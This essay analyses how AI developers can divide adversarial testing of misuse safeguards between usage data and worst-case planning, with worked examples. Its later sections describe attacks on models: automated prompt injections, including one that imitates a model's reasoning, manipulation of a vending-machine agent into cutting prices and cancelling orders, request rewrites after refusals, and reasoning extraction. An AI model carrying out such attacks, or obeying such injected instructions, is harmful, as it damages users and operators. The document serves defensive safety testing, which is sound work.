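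In *StratDef*, Rashid and Such (2022) present a malware detector that switches among several models to confuse attackers. It assumes the strongest attacker by default and relaxes that assumption only if threat intelligence or other information about its environment supports doing so. An AI developer could follow the same rule, but when detection is poor, an absence of known attackers is weak evidence for relaxing the assumption.

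### Whether to publish the weights

Publishing a testing plan can tell attackers where to look. How much this helps them depends on how uneven the plan is. An attacker who knows nothing about the four configurations and picks one at random can expect to do the following damage, compared with one who knows the plan and the losses:

| Plan | Picking at random | Knowing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| By traffic | 26 | 99 |
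| By risk | 8.3 | 33 |
| Worst case | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Under traffic or risk weighting, keeping the plan secret reduces the damage by roughly three quarters, if it stays secret. Secrecy makes little difference under the worst-case plan, because an attacker who reads it learns only that B, C and D are equally unrewarding and A is slightly less rewarding. Even with secrecy, an attacker choosing at random under the traffic plan does over 40 times as much damage as an informed attacker under the worst-case plan.

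Secrecy may not work for long. If a developer announces that it tests according to usage, attackers can guess, without seeing any figures, that rarely used tools get little attention. They can also use the developer's published statistics on how customers use its products.

In Bier and colleagues' model, the defender prefers a public allocation of defenses to a secret one because a visible defense can steer an attacker away from the most valuable targets. Brown and Cox similarly suggest that revealing credible information about research and countermeasures could persuade attackers that an attack isn't worth trying. They also warn that some attackers might use a published ranking as a guide. An attacker who assumes that the top-ranked threats are well defended might choose something from the middle of the list, and an attacker who is unsure what will work might choose whatever the defender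 ranks as most likely to succeed.

These arguments support publishing strengths more than weaknesses. A developer could announce that every configuration gets serious adversarial testing, and report how much effort its strongest safeguards withstood, without listing the testing hours for each tool. Customers and regulators would still need a way to check that the thinly tested parts are acceptable, so the developer might have to give an outside auditor the full plan. Little public evidence shows whether people who misuse AI read safety reports before choosing a target, so the size of either effect is unknown.

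### Fake traffic

If usage data determines where testing goes, an attacker might try to change that data. Researchers have studied a similar problem in local differential privacy, where each person's device adds noise to its data before sending a report. The collector uses the noisy reports to estimate how common each item is.

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2019) shows that fake users can send crafted reports that make chosen items look far more common than they are. In one test, the attack raised the combined estimated frequency of ten chosen items by 1.58, even though the frequencies of all items should add up to 1.0. Adjusting the estimates to form a proper distribution reduced the gain to 0.46, and detecting the fake users cut it almost to zero. With a different protocol, the attack still gained 0.43 after both countermeasures. *Mitigating Data Poisoning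 Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) develops defenses for a collector that doesn't know how many users are fake or which items they are promoting.

AI developers are usually in a better position. A system like Clio starts from real conversations, so each fake session counts once and the developer can examine the account behind it. In a product with ten million sessions a day, an attacker who wanted a decoy configuration to make up 10% of recorded traffic would need about 1.1 million fake sessions every day. That would be expensive and conspicuous, and it would achieve little because a dangerous configuration with 0.1% of the traffic was already getting almost no tests.

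Smaller records are easier to distort. If an attacker had added 200 decoy accounts, all using the same crude method and meant to be caught, to the 832 in Anthropic's study of banned accounts, the decoys would have made up about 19% of the total. The way Anthropic selected accounts offers some protection, because decoys would have to look convincing for long enough to reveal their methods. Monitoring that protects customers' privacy could make the problem worse. A developer that learns only the category and severity of an alert has less evidence for telling a staged attack from a real one.

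A developer can limit the damage by capping how much any one account or customer contributes to the weights, and by checking sudden changes before moving tests. The worst-case plan uses no traffic shares, so fake sessions can't change it directly, but staged attacks could still influence which threats the team considers credible.

It isn't known whether anyone has tried to mislead an AI developer's testers in this way. Attackers can more easily stay out of a configuration until they are ready to use it, since this requires no fake accounts.

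## Ways to combine usage data with adversarial testing

A developer can plan for ordinary failures and deliberate attacks at the same time. In the four-configuration example, a compromise between risk weighting and the worst-case plan keeps most of the benefit of each. Several rules produce such a compromise, but they need different data and fail in different ways. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they use traffic and adversarial testing together, but neither appears to publish how it divides its effort between them.

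### Separate budgets

The simplest approach is to set separate testing budgets for ordinary failures and attacks. The team that handles ordinary failures needs traffic shares, loss estimates and a rough idea of how quickly testing yields improvements. The attack team doesn't need traffic figures, but it must judge which attacks are credible, how much harm they could do and which configurations attackers can reach.

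Averaging the hours in the risk-weighted and worst-case plans gives the following result:

| Plan | Hours for A, B, C, D | Attacker's best option | Ordinary harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| By risk | 238, 430, 220, 112 | 33 | 0.13 |
| Average of risk and worst case | 119, 355, 215, 311 | 4.5 | 0.21 |
| Worst case | 0, 280, 210, 510 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Equal hours | 250 each | 8.2 | 0.26 |

Compared with risk weighting, the average plan cuts the attacker's best option by 86% and adds about 0.08 to ordinary harm. Switching from the average plan to the worst-case plan would reduce the attacker's best option by only another 3.9 and add 0.32 to ordinary harm. The average plan is also better than equal hours on both measures.

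The compromise works well because testing has diminishing returns. The extra hours on D remove a lot of risk, and taking them from A and B adds fairly little. If damage falls exponentially with testing hours, averaging the hours for D gives the geometric mean of the two damage figures, √(33 × 0.61) ≈ 4.5, far below their ordinary average of about 17.

This rule doesn't determine how large each budget should be. That depends on what share of harmful requests comes from adaptive attackers, which nobody knows. In the example, the average plan leads to less total harm than either risk weighting or the worst-case plan if that share is between about 0.3% and 7.6%, so a developer that is very unsure of the share could reasonably choose the average plan.

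Separate teams can also duplicate each other's work. Suppose each team gets 500 hours and makes its plan without considering the other's. Both spend time on B, which ends up with about 414 hours, while A gets 108, C gets 135 and D gets 343. The attacker's best option is then worth 3.2, and ordinary harm is 0.24. A joint plan that also gave D 343 hours would reduce ordinary harm to about 0.21.

### A testing floor

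A testing floor guarantees that a configuration gets a minimum amount of adversarial testing, however few people use it. To set one, the developer needs a complete list of configurations, as well as loss estimates good enough to identify the dangerous ones. The developer can then use traffic data to allocate the remaining testing hours.

The developer can calculate the floor from *V*, the most expected damage per attack that it is willing to accept. In the example, each configuration needs at least:

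*hᵢ* = 100 × ln(0.5 × *Lᵢ*/*V*)

With a limit of 5, D needs about 300 hours of testing and B needs 69. A and C need none, because the damage from an attack on either would be within the limit even without testing.

Setting a minimum number of hours for D can work better than averaging. If D gets 311 hours, as in the average plan, and the developer divides the other 689 hours according to risk, ordinary harm falls from 0.21 to 0.19 and the attacker's best option stays at 4.5. This is because the average plan gives C more hours than either purpose requires, and those hours reduce ordinary harm more when spent on A. Stricter limits on attacks would increase ordinary harm, which would reach about 0.34 if the developer brought every attack down to 1.

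A floor applies only to the configurations on the developer's list. Anthropic's contractor platforms would have had no floor in early 2026, because the company had overlooked them in its first risk report. Floors also require a lot of testing time when there are many dangerous configurations. Testing all 144 configurations of the hypothetical product described earlier for 300 hours each would take 43,200 hours.

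Testers can reduce this effort by checking whether a safeguard behaves the same way in similar configurations. OpenAI did so before the September 2026 launch of dots, which are always-on agents that have their own cloud computers and handle recurring work. It ran the same model in the software that runs dots and the software that runs Codex. The safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and red teaming in both setups, and they blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity in the dots setup and 85% in the Codex setup. These results make it more reasonable to apply other findings about the safeguards from one product to the other, but an attacker who adapts might still find a weakness that only one product has.

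A minimum number of testing hours also means little unless the developer specifies who does the testing. Three hundred hours of work by novices may reveal nothing about what a well-funded group could do. Zhang found that developers often leave such assumptions unstated or describe them inconsistently. A useful minimum would therefore specify the attacker's skills, resources and access, and the result testers must reach before they stop.

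Developers also need to repeat the tests for each new model, because resistance to attack can get worse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which says the company changed how both models handle high-risk requests after it saw jailbreak resistance decline.

### Usage as a tie-breaker

Under another rule, the developer groups configurations by level of harm and uses traffic only to rank those within each level. This requires rough loss estimates and a ranking by use, which are easier to get than exact figures.

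The rule is sensible for deciding what to test first if everything on a level will eventually get tested, but less suitable for deciding how much testing each configuration gets. Suppose two configurations are equally harmful, but one has ten times the traffic. The formula from the example, which minimizes ordinary harm, gives the busier one 100 × ln 10 ≈ 230 more hours. An attacker would do equal damage through either, so they should get equal hours for testing against attackers. If the budget runs out after testing the busier one, the attacker can use the other.

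The testing order also depends heavily on how broad the levels are. If one level covers losses from 20 to 200, B and D tie. B is then tested first because it has 240 times as much traffic, even though a failure in D is ten times as harmful.

### Growth in use as a trigger

A developer can also schedule new tests whenever use of a configuration grows, for example when its weekly sessions double. This rule requires regular counts, a baseline and a threshold. The developer doesn't need to read any conversations, so the rule can work for customers with zero data retention if the developer still receives counts of the tools and permissions they use.

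Configurations with few sessions will set off false alarms. If a configuration averages ten sessions a week and sessions arrive independently, the chance of 20 or more in a given week is about 0.35%. A product with 1,000 such configurations would have three or four false alarms a week, and probably more, because one customer often starts many sessions together. Ignoring small counts would reduce the false alarms but also leave out the configurations where an attacker is hardest to see.

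The trigger also comes too late for an attack that needs only a few sessions. A new configuration has no baseline, so its launch should itself be a trigger.

With a floor, the developer needs to react less quickly to growth. If D's traffic grows tenfold, as in the earlier example, ordinary harm under the average plan rises only from 0.21 to 0.25, well below the 0.42 under risk weighting.

### What depends on the invented numbers

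The losses, traffic shares and failure curve in the example are all invented, so 311 hours is not a target for real developers. If testing reduced failures half as fast in D, the attacker's best option under the average plan would be worth about 21 instead of 4.5. If instead D's loss were 2,000 rather than 200, that option would be worth 45.

The advantage of the compromise also depends on the failure curve. Under exponential decline, moving from risk weighting to the average plan reduces the attacker's best option about sevenfold. With the same hours and the formula Haensel and colleagues used, the reduction would be less than threefold.

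The result also depends on the budget. If the developer had only 500 hours and averaged the two plans for that budget, the attacker's best option would be worth about 18.

The general trade-off holds under a weaker assumption, that each extra hour of testing achieves less than the one before. Moving the first few hours from heavily tested configurations to a dangerous, neglected one then reduces ordinary users' protection only slightly, but moving later hours reduces it more. The developer needs real data on losses and test results to determine where to stop.

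### Jobs that suit telemetry

Telemetry is useful for listing the configurations that a testing floor must cover. Engineers know which tools and permissions they designed, and session records show which combinations customers use, including tools that customers added themselves. A combination that appears in the records but not in the engineers' list needs investigation. Combinations that appear only in the engineers' list matter too, because an attacker may be the first to use them.

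Usage data can also show whether safeguards block legitimate work. OpenAI tested an automated reviewer that approves or rejects some of an agent's actions before they happen. It replayed 5,000 unedited requests from its employees' use of dots to see how many the reviewer would reject. OpenAI used a separate set of artificial cases to check whether the reviewer caught actions it should reject.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer safeguard blocks with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across its chat, programming and Cowork products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocks can't confirm that, because weaker safeguards would also block less.

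Testers therefore have to measure how often safeguards refuse harmless requests as well as how well they stop dangerous ones. SecureBio, an outside organization, found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biological requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. If harmless requests are 10,000 times as common as dangerous ones, even a small rise in wrongful refusals will affect far more people than the improvement does. The trade may still be worthwhile, given the harm a biological attack could do.

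Testers can also turn real sessions into attack tests. To test the automated reviewer, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra edit real dots sessions so that an acceptable action became unacceptable, for example by deleting the sentence in which the user gave permission. OpenAI made 30 cases in each of six categories, including destructive actions and unapproved spending. These cases involve agents exceeding a user's instructions, but a red team could use the same method to test for misuse by changing what the user wants the agent to do.

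OpenAI has similarly built cybersecurity test environments for agents from records of real sessions. It considers them much more realistic than its earlier, wholly artificial ones. The usage data affects what these tests look like but doesn't determine how many tests each kind of attack gets.

### Finding attacks before they appear in traffic

Expert red teams can look for attacks that no customer has tried. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave four private organizations more information than ordinary users get, including which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own testers, who could also read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. The extra access makes weaknesses easier to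 find, so a developer can learn about some of them before an attacker without that access does.

Bug bounties bring in testers whose methods the developer didn't choose. Besides the public bounty for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic ran a private one that received 2,000 submissions and found no jailbreaks, according to SC Media. In a separate test, the company 10a Labs tried for 20 hours without success to create ransomware with an older model protected by Fable's safeguards.

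These results didn't mean that the safeguards were secure. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls on the models. When the models returned in July, Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. A bounty covers only what participants think to try in the time they have, so even 100,000 attempts can miss a technique that someone thinks of later.

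Automated attack search can try far more variations than human red-teamers can. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attack model that OpenAI trained by having it compete repeatedly against other models. GPT-Red earned rewards for causing failures, while the defending models earned them for resisting attacks and finishing their tasks. On a set of agent scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red found successful prompt injections against GPT-5.1 in 84%, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

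An early version of GPT-Red also found a new class of attack, which imitates the target model's reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's instructions as part of that reasoning. Some of these attacks worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. After OpenAI used the attacks in training, the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol fell below 10%.

In another experiment, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practiced on a simulation, then used its attack on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Because GPT-Red practiced in the simulation, the live machine's records would have shown little sign of the attack beforehand.

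Prompt injection is only indirect evidence about misuse. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) tested misuse more directly by running automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Judges confirmed 1,620 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. Nearly all came from attacks in which another model rewrote its request after a refusal, and most of these successful attacks took one or two rewrites.

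If this pattern is common, a developer could run a short adaptive attack on every configuration as a minimum test without using many resources. The strongest safeguards would still need longer searches. OpenAI improved its classifiers for GPT-5.6 using universal jailbreaks that it found through intensive automated searches.

Automated search can also test whether a fix worked. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes attempts to extract a model's private reasoning, which someone could use to train a competing model without the same safeguards. Automated attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. OpenAI combines these tests with investigations of coordinated extraction attempts by real users.

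Improvements like these can be misleading, because a model may have learned to resist only the attacks it trained on. OpenAI therefore built a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of which came from an attacker model it had not used to create training data. The refusal rate rose from 59.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% with GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity prompts, and from 10.3% to 98.2% for the most severe biological prompts. The comparison still exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

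Human testers can find problems that automated search misses. Before launching dots, OpenAI ran 100 tests, in each of which an agent received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. Another 2,638 attempts, in which the attacker kept revising an email, also failed. Yet human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for permission, and OpenAI changed its policies as a result. GPT-Red's large advantage over people in one set of scenarios is a poor reason to stop using human testers.

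A test result for one kind of attack may not apply to another. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection test by the company Gray Swan. Its scores on coding and computer-use safety tests, however, fell between those of two earlier models.

Developers can use capability forecasts to anticipate harms that no current user can cause. These forecasts combine tests of what models can do now with judgments about what later models will be able to do. The security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak that gave someone full access to Astra's skills would probably be more harmful than the same jailbreak on Sol, even if traffic stayed the same. The developer should therefore raise its estimate of the loss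 in the testing formula.

OpenAI is also preparing for models that could help experts create new biological threats. It is developing four attack scenarios and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to discuss them and the tests for future models. Such forecasts can be wrong, but a developer that waits for evidence of misuse in its usage data may not have time to build a safeguard.

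### What developers say they do

For rare but severe risks, OpenAI relies on traditional tests rather than replayed traffic. It tests its misuse monitors on borderline cases from traffic, conversations its investigators supplied, and artificial examples of behavior not seen in production.

In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI comes closest to stating a rule for weighting attacks. It prioritizes jailbreaks that people can reuse widely, but keeps narrower ones if they would enable an important step toward severe harm. Its planning scenarios include an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack on industrial controls, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

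Usage has more influence on some of OpenAI's other choices. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings available to users because these account for the vast majority of use. It ran capability tests at maximum effort to measure the limits of what the models could do. The low setting works well for estimating ordinary failures, but an attacker can choose a higher one, so tests of misuse safeguards also need to cover the settings where the model is most capable.

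OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that models and safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and again before public release. These reviews can set a minimum level of testing, because even a model with no customers has to pass them.

Anthropic's 2025 account of its safeguards describes a framework for considering how likely a misuse is and how many people it could affect, although Anthropic says this is not a formal grading system. Outside experts on subjects such as terrorism and child safety identify concerns and test the model with difficult prompts. For cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass harm, Anthropic tests its safeguards against specific threat models.

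Anthropic studies its own traffic and banned accounts, and it also watches hacker forums and messaging platforms. It may learn of a method from the forums before anyone uses it on Claude.

Neither company appears to publish what share of its testing goes to ordinary failures and what share to attacks, and the split can't be worked out from their figures for computing time. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red teaming for GPT-6 Astra used 200,000 hours on an A100 chip, but this leaves out the computing that the attacking models used. The figure for GPT-5.6 was higher, at 700,000 hours, but that doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra less, because the newer figure is partial and the attackers had become more efficient.

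OpenAI keeps a more detailed safeguards report private, partly because some of the information could help attackers. But if a company published only its total effort for each broad purpose, outsiders could still see whether that effort matched its stated priorities.

### Checking the weights afterwards

A developer can find out later whether it focused its tests in the right places only if it recorded its plan and expectations beforehand. Zhang compares stating assumptions about attackers in advance to medical researchers filing an analysis plan before a trial. A testing team could record the hours it plans to spend testing each configuration, its reasons, and the failures it expects to remain.

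The developer should compare each configuration's share of incidents with the forecast, not with its share of testing hours, because a configuration with a lot of successful testing should have few incidents left. Under the average plan in the example, A should account for about 50% of the remaining ordinary harm, B for 32%, C for 16% and D for 2%. If C accounted for 40%, the developer would know that it had misjudged C's traffic, loss or response to testing.

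Incidents are much less informative about rare configurations. After 311 hours of testing, D's safeguard should fail on about 2.2% of harmful requests. If 20 harmful requests reached D in a year, there would be a 64% chance of no failures. If the true failure rate were three times as high, the chance would still be 25%. A year without incidents would therefore be weak evidence that D had received enough testing, even if the developer detected every failure.

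Bug bounties can supply the missing evidence if the developer accounts for how many hours participants spent on each configuration. Suppose they find two serious jailbreaks in 900 hours on B and one in 20 hours on D. D then has about 22 times as many findings per hour. One finding is too few for a precise estimate, but it is a good reason to test D further. The developer could also reserve perhaps 5% of its adversarial testing for configurations chosen at random, so that the check doesn't depend on the judgments it is meant to test.

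Reviewers also need to grade the severity of each finding, and could use Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic has also published a list of the harms that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. With such a list, reviewers can tell whether a safeguard failed to stop a harm it was designed to prevent or the harm was outside its scope.

The right response to a missed attack depends on how much testing that area of misuse received. If testers spent hundreds of hours on it and still missed the attack, they probably need different methods or different people. If they spent almost none, the priority weights were probably wrong. The jailbreak that led to export controls on Fable 5 would be a good case to examine this way, but outsiders would need to know how Anthropic divided its testing before launch.

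Developers can also review past traffic to see whether a known method has spread, although they may miss attackers who disguised their requests well. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reports that a researcher gave Anthropic examples of output that supposedly came from Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that some of it came from elsewhere and that the rest was general, publicly available information. It then reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

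For GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it would reproduce reported jailbreaks, add protections and test again. To improve the next testing plan as well, a developer would have to record how many hours of testing the affected configuration had received before the report, and change the plan's weights if testers kept missing similar jailbreaks in areas with little testing.
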